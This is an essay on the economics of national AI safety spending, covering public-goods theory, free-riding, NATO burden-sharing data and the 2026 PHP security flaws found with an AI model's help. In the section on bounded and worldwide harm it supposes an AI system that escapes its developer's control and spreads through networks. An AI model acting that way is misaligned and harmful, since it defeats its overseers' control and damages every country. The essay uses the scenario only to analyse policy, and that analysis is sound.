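# Home benefits and global benefits in national spending on AI safety

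## Which benefits of AI safety spending stay in the country that pays?

AI safety is work that aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments fund part of this work. Some of the money goes to domestic resilience, meaning measures such as cyber defence, disease surveillance and incident response that help a country withstand, contain or recover from AI-enabled harm. Some goes to securing laboratories so that thieves and foreign intelligence services cannot copy a powerful model or the methods behind it. Governments can also regulate their own frontier developers (the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models), which requires paying for inspectors and testers. They can also fund alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend.

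Some AI safety spending mainly benefits residents of the country that pays, while some also benefits other countries. A hospital network that survives an AI-assisted attack serves the patients who use it. A published method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models is open to every laboratory, including those in countries that paid nothing. Economists analyse this difference with the theory of public goods, which supplies most of the terms needed here.

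### Public goods between states

Two tests sort goods into types. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the provider can withhold it from those who do not pay. Textbooks usually treat the parties as individuals, but for government spending the relevant parties are states. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply both tests at the international level in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the idea of a public good fits advanced AI.

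Blomquist and colleagues give examples of each combination. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good because its members can exclude outsiders but do not use it up. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, since any fleet can fish them and each catch leaves fewer fish for the others. A stable climate is a pure public good because no state can be excluded from it and one state's benefit does not reduce another's.

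A good can meet the tests for a public good within a country and fail them between countries. National defence is the usual example. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), treats it as a public good that states finance through compulsory taxes and sometimes conscription, because citizens would otherwise leave each other to pay. An army protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers, but it does not protect a neighbouring country unless the two are allied. A national cyber-emergency team is public in the same limited way if it helps any domestic firm that asks but refuses requests from abroad.

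Law and technology also affect what a provider can withhold. Barrett's example is a fishery, which is open to all until someone enforces a licence system. On the high seas, exclusion may be technically possible, but international law does not permit it. A pure global public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from any country and that one country's use does not reduce for others. Such goods are rare, as Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's later book, with clean air and disease eradication among the closest examples. It is therefore safer to treat the pure case as one end of a scale.

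### Excludable and localised benefits

A benefit can stay in the country that pays for it because it is excludable, meaning that the state can withhold it from others. For example, a government laboratory might develop a secret method for testing whether a model will help build weapons. The method would work just as well abroad, but foreigners don't have it because the state hasn't shared it. A benefit can also stay at home because it is localised, meaning that it reaches residents because of where they live, without the state excluding anyone. A hardened power grid, for example, benefits the people who live in the area it serves.

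The distinction matters because a state can trade a benefit only if it can withhold it. It can offer an ally the secret method in return for money, test data or a promise to adopt similar rules, and refuse if the ally offers too little. No foreign government would pay for the reliability of a grid that does not serve its people. It might pay for the grid's engineering plans, but those are a separate, excludable good.

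States have reasons to withhold safety methods even when they could sell them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several risks of cooperating, including that a safety advance may also make AI systems more capable and that the gain may go mainly to a rival. Blomquist and colleagues expect that countries may keep safety tools private to protect a technological lead, though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. A state that withholds these tools leaves its own residents exposed to failures in the rival's less safe system.

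### Counting home and global benefits

Let c be the cost of a programme. The home benefit, h, is the part of the programme's benefit that only residents of the paying state can receive. The global benefit, g, is the total of the part that reaches all countries, including the paying state's portion. The national share, s, is the fraction of the global benefit that goes to the paying state's residents. The national return is what those residents gain per unit of cost, (h + s × g) / c. The world return is what everyone gains per unit of cost, (h + g) / c.

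Take an invented programme that costs 10, with a home benefit of 12, a global benefit of 100 and a national share of 4 per cent:

national return = (12 + 0.04 × 100) / 10 = 1.6; world return = (12 + 100) / 10 = 11.2

The home benefit is about a tenth of the programme's total benefit but three-quarters of what the paying country gets back. This is why states tend to underpay for global benefits, a tendency that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to each actor's preference that others bear the costs.

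An excludable benefit counts in h while the state withholds it and in g once the state publishes it. A localised benefit stays in h whatever the state decides. Gains that reach only a few neighbouring countries fit neither h nor g. They are spillovers (gains or losses that a country's spending causes abroad) but not global benefits. KEI's *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which calls a public good "international" as soon as its benefits cross the producing country's border, a much weaker condition than reaching everyone.

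A country's share of the benefits, s, can also differ from its share of world population. Barrett, writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, explains that protecting the ozone layer promised far more to industrial countries than to developing ones, partly because the layer thins most near the poles and partly because the extra radiation harms light-skinned people most. A country whose economy relies heavily on AI presumably gets a larger share of the gain from reliable AI than its share of world population. The value of s can't be looked up in a table, and it will differ from one programme to the next.

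### Bounded harm and worldwide catastrophe

How a programme's benefit divides between h and g also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. An AI-enabled attack can close hospitals in one country without affecting any other, whereas a worldwide catastrophe affects every country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his classification of risks. According to *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he grades a risk by its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects them). The essay objects that his scale of scope mixes extent in space with extent in time. Only extent in space is needed to separate home benefits from global ones.

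Whether a national team that watches networks for AI-enabled attacks produces h or g depends on the harm it is dealing with. When it protects the country's own hospitals from an attack, nearly all of its benefit is h. The same team, with the same staff and budget, might instead detect an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, is spreading through networks everywhere, and will do irreversible damage to all countries unless someone stops it. If the team's warning helps to stop the system, every country gains, and the benefit is g. If the warning fails, residents suffer with everyone else, and h is close to zero. A government that wants a single figure for h therefore has to add up the expected home benefit over all the harms it has in mind, and two governments that disagree about which harms are likely will calculate different national returns for identical programmes.

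Home benefits also depend on the intensity of the harm. *Endgame Philosophy* describes Bostrom's distinction between "terminal" events, which end or permanently cripple the group they strike, and "endurable" ones. If a harm is global but endurable, a country still has something to protect at home. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, Barrett discusses the example of bioterrorism, where a pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. Because each state receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention, he expects states to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A stockpile has a large h in a pandemic that most people survive, but an h near zero in a terminal event.

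Even limited harms can affect other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of an exchange among scientists from different countries, argues that a few high-profile incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits, so even competitors have an interest in sharing certain safety information. This is plausible, but the document refers to history only in general terms and does not measure the effect. Its claim that no country benefits when AI incidents occur is too strong, since an attack that cripples one state's power grid may benefit that state's enemy.

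The boundary between home and global benefits is not always clear. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many immediate safety problems, such as unreliable infrastructure, appear first at local or regional level. But they also list systemic failures in AI-dependent infrastructure among the risks that cross borders. Both classifications seem right, because a failure confined to one power grid is a local problem that becomes global if the same software fails in every grid.

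### Barrett's classes of global public good

The size of g also depends on what other countries do and how their efforts combine. In *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the economic literature, Buchholz and Sandler (2021) call this the "aggregator technology" and list it as one of four properties that define a global public good, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and the range of the spillover. Barrett (2007) organised his book *Why Cooperate?* around it. The table gives the four of his classes that bear on AI safety. A fifth, coordination, covers common standards such as those for measuring time.

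| Class | What the supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Eradicating polio | Yes, except where countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change | Yes |
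| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |

The same spending can therefore produce a large global benefit or none. When a good depends on the single best effort, a smaller second project helps only as insurance in case the best one fails. Polio vaccines are a good of this kind. Researchers in the United States developed them for American patients, and the rest of the world now uses them. With a weakest-link good, extra effort by a country that already does well adds nothing while another country does badly. For example, one country that fails to eliminate polio undoes every other country's effort to eradicate it.

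AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term consequences of AI, applied these classes to parts of what it called friendly AI, meaning artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly surpasses human abilities) that is safe and deployed for the benefit of humanity. The technical part is to keep such a system under control and give it the intended values. AI Impacts classed this as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, because one country could solve the problem for all and might find it worthwhile to do so alone. Another part is political. A government that controls a superintelligence could capture the benefits for its own country or its allies. Preventing this requires governments to hold back, so it is a case of mutual restraint.

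AI Impacts concluded from this division that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at the technical part, provided they were not racing each other. That condition may well not hold, since AI Impacts expected in the same essay that fear of a rival's advantage could easily start a race in which speed comes before safety. The analysis also assumes that governments lead the development of AI, which AI Impacts acknowledged was not the case in 2016.

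The asteroid comparison has a weakness too. Deflecting an asteroid protects every country without any action on their part, but an alignment method protects the world only if the developers of dangerous systems use it. Finding the method may be a single best effort, but getting every developer to apply it looks more like a weakest-link problem. The classification by Blomquist and colleagues fits this reading. They classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a single best effort. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link problems, because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. They count shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, which needs broad participation to keep developers from moving to wherever the rules are lightest.

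Some states may also not see mutual restraint as a benefit. Anomaly criticised Barrett for stretching the term "public good" to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, and stressed the difference between outcomes that people collectively desire and outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. A government that expects to win a race to superintelligence may not want restraint. It would see a promise to hold back as a loss and would need something in return.

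### The core good and the tools that supply it

Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good of AI safety from the tools and resources that supply it. In the technical version of their scheme, the core good is safe and controllable AI systems and the resulting freedom from catastrophic failures. This benefit crosses borders and nobody can ration it. The tools, which include assessment frameworks, verification protocols and emergency response systems, "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". Computing power, research money and specialised staff are both, since a researcher who works full-time for one institute is not available to another. The knowledge researchers produce often behaves like a public good. Intellectual property can restrict it for a while, but AI safety researchers tend to publish openly, and Blomquist and colleagues expect the knowledge to influence practice across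 the field eventually.

A secret tool can therefore supply a global benefit. If a laboratory uses an unpublished control method on its own model and prevents a failure that would have hurt every country, preventing that failure counts towards g, while the commercial or military advantage of having the method counts towards h. A patent or trade secret can also keep a safety tool from foreign developers and so lead to an accident that harms people everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues leave the question of whether such cases exist to further research, but their own account of borderless risk suggests that they probably do.

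Their paper also indicates that states are likely to share safety tools that reveal little about how to build powerful AI, and to be most reluctant to share alignment research. Incident response protocols, testing procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be developed without making AI systems more capable. Alignment research is harder to separate from capabilities, and so is work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Better interpretability, the ability to see what happens inside a model, can help an overseer and can also help a developer build a more powerful system. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much capability comes with a given safety advance.

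## How does the mix of home and global benefits change the incentive to free-ride?

When AI safety spending abroad produces a global benefit, a state gains from it without paying. This gives the state a reason to free-ride, which means spending less on a shared benefit because others fund it. An example with invented figures shows how large the resulting shortfall in spending can be, first for a programme with only a global benefit and then for one that also has a home benefit.

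### A programme with only a global benefit

Let G be what all countries together spend on a safety programme, in billions of pounds. The worldwide benefit, also in billions of pounds, is:

worldwide benefit = 2A√G, with A = 4

Returns diminish because the benefit grows with the square root of total spending. The first £1bn produces a benefit of £8bn, but doubling that to £16bn takes £4bn in total. To decide whether to spend more, a government needs to know the return on the next pound, which is A/√G. It is £4 when total spending is £1bn, £2 at £4bn and £1 at £16bn. The world optimum is therefore £16bn, since any pound beyond that returns less than it costs.

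Spending is at the optimum when one more pound would bring all countries a combined gain of one pound. Paul Samuelson gave this condition for public goods in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A government that counts only its own residents' gains stops when their gain from the next pound equals its cost. For a state with a national share of 0.25, the next pound brings residents a gain of 0.25 × 4/√G, where G is spending in billions of pounds. This gain falls to £1 when G is 1, so the state spends £1bn and its residents get £2bn of benefit.

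A smaller state with a national share of 0.05 would spend £40m if nobody else paid. But once the larger state has spent £1bn, another pound from the smaller state would bring its residents only 20p of benefit, so it spends nothing and still receives £400m of benefit. Every other state with a share below 0.25 would make the same choice, so the total stays at £1bn, a sixteenth of the optimum, however many such states there are.

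In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) reached the same result with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more and buys all of it. The alliance has too little defence, and Big Atlantis pays a bigger share of the cost than it gets of the benefit. They added that the small ally often has the stronger bargaining position, because the large ally loses more if it carries out a threat to withhold its forces and has little to gain from the small ally's contribution.

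Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to individuals in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually too small for anyone to contribute voluntarily. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this role in AI safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect other countries. But they warn that great powers acting separately could intensify a race and reduce the benefit.

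### How one state's spending displaces another's

Suppose the small state pays its £40m anyway, perhaps because its voters demand it. The large state still wants total spending to be £1bn, so it cuts its own budget to £960m. The total hasn't changed, so the world is no safer.

Displacement is exactly pound for pound here because the example leaves out income effects. In practice, a government that receives free safety from abroad is a little richer and may spend part of the saving on more safety. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) includes these effects and shows that moving a small amount of wealth between contributors does not change the total supply of the public good.

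Suppose two states each have 30 to divide between a shared programme and everything else. Each wants the programme's total budget to equal half the sum of its own money and the other state's contribution. They settle on 10 each, a total of 20, because half of 30 + 10 is 20. If 5 moves from the first state to the second, the first cuts its contribution to 5 and the second raises its contribution to 15. The total is still 20, and each state still has 20 left for other things. An international levy that took 5 from the first state and spent it on the programme would also leave these amounts unchanged, because that state would cut its voluntary contribution by 5.

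Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that this neutrality holds only if the money moves between contributors and all of them continue to contribute. If 12 moves from the first state to the second, the first stops contributing, the second pays 21 and the total rises. Transfers from states that contribute nothing can also raise the total. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which two non-contributors each give a dollar to the only contributor. The contributor spends some of the extra $2 on the public good, and all three are better off if that increase is worth more than a dollar to each donor. The donors have to act together because neither would gain by giving alone.

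Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the pure public-good model implies the proportion of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. But many people give to charity, so Andreoni concluded that the model needed other motives for giving. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, displacement can be complete, partial or more than complete.

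Fear can stop a country from cutting its own defence spending at all when an ally spends more. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American mobilisation was adding to Allied strength. In an all-out war, a country may spend everything it gains from an ally's help on more defence.

Other countries' spending can increase a state's willingness to pay. Besley and Dixit, in *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world*, modelled climate disasters whose probability rises with greenhouse gases along an S-shaped curve. In their numerical results, a region was willing to pay more for emission cuts if other regions were also cutting. One likely reason is that a region acting alone hardly changes the odds when the risk is near the top of the curve. If AI catastrophe follows a similar curve, a state might hold back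 because others are doing too little, and a promise from them to match its spending could persuade it to act. Nobody knows the shape of that curve for AI, and Besley and Dixit calculated what regions would be willing to pay rather than what rival governments would spend.

### Adding a home benefit

Many safety programmes also protect the country that runs them. Suppose each pound in the example adds to the global benefit as before and also returns 50p at home. The large state stops when 0.25 × 4/√G + 0.5 equals 1, which happens at £4bn. The world optimum also rises, because the payer's 50p counts in the worldwide sum. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on goods that are only partly public, gives the general rule that the values of all the components should add up to the cost. Here that means 4/√G + 0.5 = 1, or £64bn.

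| | Global benefit only | Plus 50p per pound at home |
|---|---|---|
| World optimum | £16bn | £64bn |
| Large state's spending | £1bn | £4bn |
| Small state's spending if alone | £0.04bn | £0.16bn |
| Small state's spending once the large state has paid | £0 | £0 |
| Actual spending as a share of the optimum | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The 50p home benefit works like a half-price discount. The large state spends four times as much, but the world should also spend four times as much, so the proportional gap stays the same while the absolute gap grows from £15bn to £60bn. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that purely national benefits make underprovision less severe. In this example, that holds only if spending is compared with the old optimum of £16bn, which ignores the home benefit.

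The small state still pays nothing. After the large state has spent £4bn, a pound from the small state would bring it 50p in home benefit and 10p from its share of the global benefit, a total of 60p. If the large state's home return stayed at 50p, the small state would start paying once its own home return on the first pounds exceeded 90p. If the home return rose in both countries, the large state would spend more, which would reduce the global benefit from another pound. At a home return of 80p in both, for example, the large state would spend £25bn, and the small state's share of the global benefit from another pound would fall to 4p. If both countries have the same home return, the small state starts paying only when that return is more than a pound.

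If each of the first pounds the small state spends brings more than a pound of benefit at home, it will spend them whatever other governments do. A strong home benefit therefore ends complete free-riding. Partial free-riding can continue, because the home benefit of each extra pound falls as the programme grows, and the state may stop earlier than it would if no other government were spending.

Suppose the small state's home benefit starts at £1.50 per pound and falls by 10p with every £10m it spends, while the large state still gets 50p. The small state now spends £60m, compared with about £110m if the large state had paid nothing and £100m at the world optimum. The large state wants the same £4bn total as before, so it cuts its budget by £60m. The small state is no longer a complete free-rider, but the global benefit hasn't increased. If the large state's home return also fell as it spent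 more, it would cut by less than £60m, because each further cut would remove more valuable protection at home.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, analysed such purchases, which they called joint production because one purchase supplies both a private and a public benefit. They preferred the term "easy riding" for contributions that are too small but not zero, and proposed measuring it as actual provision divided by optimal provision. In the table above, that ratio is 1/16.

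In their model, how a state responds to spending abroad depends on whether home and global benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If they are strong complements, a state can spend more when others do. For example, the first pounds a small country spends on an emergency response team might return 80p each if it learns of attacks only after they hit. If a larger state's monitoring network begins to send early warnings, those pounds might return £1.10 each, and the small country would set up the team. If the two benefits are substitutes, the warnings would let the small country spend less on its own monitoring.

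Complementarity also changes what happens as more countries join. Cornes and Sandler drew a case in which going from two parties to four brings spending closer to the optimum, and concluded that a larger group could either reduce or worsen underprovision. They also found that, even without a home benefit, identical parties may settle into unequal roles, where one expects little from the other and pays most of the cost, while the other expects a lot and pays little. Two equally rich states with the same exposure to AI risk could therefore end up with very different safety budgets.

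Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that allies that distrust each other may coordinate less well but have larger combined forces, because each ally's army also protects it against the others. Total spending on AI safety could likewise rise if governments that distrust foreign testers each pay for their own, though much of the extra money might go on repeating the same tests.

### When the best or weakest effort decides

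So far, we have assumed that a pound adds the same amount to the global benefit whoever spends it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this case with goods whose supply depends on the largest effort (best-shot) or the smallest (weakest-link), two of the classes that Barrett later used. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) corrected a diagram in his 1983 paper and explained where two unequal parties end up in the weakest-link case.

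Weakest-link goods weaken the motive to free-ride, since no one else's effort can replace a missing contribution. Suppose two states each receive half of the worldwide benefit, with the same formula as before and no home benefit. If the benefit depends on their combined spending, they stop at a total of £4bn, although the optimum is £16bn. If it depends on the smaller of their two contributions, each is willing to spend up to £4bn provided the other does the same. Spending £4bn each is also the world optimum in this case, because both states have to pay for every increase and each bears half the cost for half the benefit.

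The result is much worse for unequal states. With shares of 0.25 and 0.05, the small state will spend no more than £40m, and the large state has no reason to spend more than that. Hirshleifer's corrected diagram puts the outcome at the most that the less willing party will contribute. The optimum is still £4bn each. The small state stops at £40m because it gains too little from the programme to spend more. It is not free-riding, because it gets nothing from any extra spending by the large state.

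A home benefit in the small state is much more useful here than when spending adds up. A home return of 50p raises the small state's limit from £40m to £160m, and the large state will match it. When spending adds up, the same return leaves the small state paying nothing. The large state could also pay to raise the small state's spending. At £40m each, one more pound from both would bring the large state £5 of benefit, so it would gain even if it paid both pounds itself. But if the small state expects that help, it has a reason to free-ride by cutting its own budget and waiting.

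Free-riding is strongest with best-effort goods, because a smaller project adds nothing once someone has a better one. The state with a share of 0.25 pays £1bn, and everyone else does best by paying nothing. A small state can still have reason to run its own project for the home benefit. With the home return that starts at £1.50, it would spend £50m, but the world would gain nothing from the project while the large state's was better. If two states are equally large, each would pay if the other didn't, so both may wait.

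Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expecting the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-effort goods. The results strongly confirmed this when participants chose in turn. A cabinet setting a budget has more at stake than a participant in an experiment and knows less about the other players, so the findings are better evidence for the logic than for the size of the effect. Sandler (2006) used Hirshleifer's analysis to compare alliance budgets, counter-terrorism and efforts to stop the spread of weapons, and found that a policy that suits one way of combining efforts can be wrong for another.

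In AI safety, a home benefit has different effects at different stages. If the search for an alignment method depends on the best effort, a small state's home benefit mostly leads it to fund a weaker duplicate of that effort. If adoption of the method depends on the weakest effort, a home benefit in the least willing country could help everyone.

### Evidence from NATO budgets

Researchers have tested this theory mainly on military alliances. Olson and Zeckhauser tested it on NATO. If members were free-riding, those with larger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 members by gross national product (GNP, a measure of national income) and by the percentage of GNP they spent on defence, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse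 of the other.

They made similar comparisons for the United Nations (UN), foreign aid and NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots.

| What Olson and Zeckhauser compared with economic size | Countries and year | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a percentage of GNP | 14 NATO members, 1964 | 0.490 |
| UN contributions relative to assessed quota | 97 UN members, 1961 | 0.404 |
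| Foreign aid as a percentage of national income | Aid donors, 1960 | 0.770 |
| Foreign aid as a percentage of GNP | 12 aid donors, 1962 | 0.439 |
| NATO infrastructure payments as a percentage of national income | 14 NATO members, 1960 | −0.538 |

All the correlations except the 1962 figure for aid were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The NATO result also held for a separate set of defence figures from 1960, with a correlation of 0.635. Adjusting for income per person did not weaken it, so the pattern was not simply due to richer populations spending more.

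Portugal is the main exception in the defence figures. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 per cent of GNP on defence, second only to the 9.0 per cent of the United States. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time, and Olson and Zeckhauser used that war as their example of a national goal unrelated to NATO. Leaving Portugal out of their 1964 table raises the correlation from 0.490 to about 0.73. One country can't prove much, but Portugal spent heavily, as a small state with a large home benefit would be expected to.

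The infrastructure figures show the opposite pattern, with smaller members paying a larger percentage of their income. NATO members split the cost of each project by agreed percentages, so a member that supported an extra pound of spending paid only part of it. In the example with A = 4, suppose every state pays a share of each pound equal to its share of the benefit. The large state would then pay 25p towards each pound and support spending up to £16bn, where its gain from the next pound falls to 25p. The small state would pay 5p and choose the same total, so cost-sharing removes the gap in this example.

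However, the comparison can't separate the effect of cost-sharing on infrastructure spending from the effect of home benefits, because both would lead smaller members to pay more. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that all the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries. Construction also brought those countries foreign currency. Olson and Zeckhauser considered cost-sharing more important than these home benefits.

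The main NATO result has another weakness. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, observed that most studies had found a link between allies' economic size and their defence burdens, but few had checked whether the link also existed among states outside alliances. Large countries might spend more for reasons of their own, such as global ambitions. If so, some of what looks like free-riding by small allies would appear even without an alliance.

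Changes within NATO offer a better test of home benefits, because they show the same allies under different conditions. Cornes and Sandler described work by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler on a change in military doctrine, which they dated to 1973. NATO had relied mostly on nuclear deterrence, which protected all members at once. Under the new doctrine of "flexible response", it would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces before turning to nuclear weapons. European members now needed troops and equipment to defend their own territory. A tank protecting one border can't protect another, and its owner can withdraw it for national purposes, so more of the benefit stayed with the state that paid.

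Murdoch and Sandler expected members to become less likely to cut their own budgets, and thought they might raise them, when their allies spent more. According to Cornes and Sandler, data for nine allies strongly supported this. The finding fits joint production, but the change in doctrine both increased home benefits and made conventional and nuclear forces complements. The finding therefore doesn't show that a home benefit unrelated to the shared one would have the same effect.

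The pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found, in which rich allies carried the defence burden of poor ones, had mostly disappeared by the 2000s. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu found almost no evidence of it from 1999 to 2009, and the first signs of it in 2010. A shift towards country-specific benefits could explain this. But if allies were paying mainly for their own protection, those that benefited more should have paid more, and after 2002 they found no match between burdens and their measures of benefit.

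## What does domestic resilience do for other countries and for global prevention?

Domestic resilience mainly benefits the country that pays for it, but it can also stop harm from spreading to other countries or divert harm to them. It may also change how much a government will spend to prevent harm at its source.

### Who gains from each kind of resilience

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts resilience measures by what they do. Some make a shock less likely or less severe, some keep essential services going during it, some restore normal life afterwards, and some change society so that the next shock does less damage. The report's examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI, and it found little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI-enabled harm.

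A hospital can defend itself against cyberattacks by dividing its network into sections so that an intruder can't move between them, and by keeping offline backups so that it can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. Both measures mainly protect the hospital's own patients. Other countries gain a little, because a gang that collects no ransom has less money for its next attack. Sharing knowledge about attacks benefits other countries much more widely, because once someone publishes the fix for a software flaw, anyone who runs that software can install it.

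Biological measures vary more in how much they help other countries. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Refusing the order protects everyone the pathogen could have reached, unless the customer can buy the same sequence from a supplier in another country. Surveillance that finds an outbreak early protects nearby residents first. It also helps other countries if the government contains the outbreak or warns them, though a government that fears travel bans may prefer not to report it. The British government plans to set up a £100m AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. How much the lab helps other countries will depend on how quickly it shares what it finds. A vaccine stockpile mostly benefits residents,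 since a dose given to a resident can't be given to someone abroad, although vaccinated people may also pass on fewer infections.

Incident response means containing an attack or failure and restoring the interrupted services. Users of those services gain most, including foreign users of the same bank, port or cloud provider. A team that contains an attack quickly may also stop it from reaching networks abroad, and it can help others by sharing what it learns. Bengio and colleagues note that developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a European Union (EU) code that commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those reports help other regions only if the office shares the lessons from them.

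| Measure | What it protects | Who gains most | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | One organisation's data | Its users | Less ransom money for criminals |
| Published software fix | Systems that install it | Users in all countries | The fix, and clues for attackers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Anyone a pathogen could reach | All countries, if foreign suppliers also screen | Fewer pathogens, or orders moved elsewhere |
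| Outbreak detection | People near the outbreak | Residents | Warnings and fewer infected travellers |
| Vaccine stockpile | People who receive doses | Residents | Somewhat less transmission |
| Incident response | Services under attack | Their users | Containment, and lessons if shared |

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that builds web pages on a server before sending them to a visitor. About 70 per cent of the world's websites use it, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

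According to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*, the security firm Calif found the flaws in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported them independently. The consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person decided where the model should look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

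Governments responded by taking websites offline. The Dutch shutdowns included DigiD, the national digital identity service, and Belgium's foreign ministry closed its sites although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). A shutdown keeps attackers away from residents' data, but residents lose the service while it lasts, so most of the benefit and disruption fall at home. Other countries also gain something, because attackers could use a hijacked server to launch further attacks, as James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told The Korea Times.

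The patch helped far more countries. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install it or take their systems offline, and authorities in Japan and the EU issued similar calls. A platform affiliated with China's industry ministry did the same, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Once published, the patch was close to a pure global public good, since even rival governments could use it.

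Before publication, however, knowledge of the flaws was excludable. Satter, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) report in *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* that the White House learned of the flaws on the Friday before the release. That gave the US government several days to prepare while most of the world did not know. The developers had a good reason for secrecy, since a public warning would also have reached attackers. But the secrecy did not fully work. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against one of its decoy systems on 17 October, and details appeared on a hacker forum three days later.

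Publishing the patch put anyone who did not install it at greater risk, because attackers could study the patch to find the flaw. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the hours before the announcement. DT Next quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that the number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions.

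The benefit of the patch therefore depended on who installed it. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that about a week after the release, the security firm Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services with a fixed version and 32.5 million without one. The United States had 3.2 million of the fixed services and 10.3 million of the vulnerable ones. The true proportion of fixed services is uncertain, because more than 60 million services worldwide didn't report a version, and some that reported an old version had probably received the fix without changing their version number. Old software was part of the problem. PHP's developers no longer regularly update version 8.1 or earlier, although Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) notes that they provided limited fixes for some old versions.

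Finding and writing the patch was close to a single best effort, because one good fix could serve every country. Each installation mainly helps the server's owner, because a patched server stays safe from these flaws even if millions of others are unpatched. It helps others less, by denying attackers a possible base. Installing the patch was therefore not a weakest-link problem like eradicating polio.

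Nobody knows how much damage the patch and the shutdowns prevented. Three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought the danger was smaller than it first appeared, because the flaws were hard to exploit outside a demonstration. Card cautioned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

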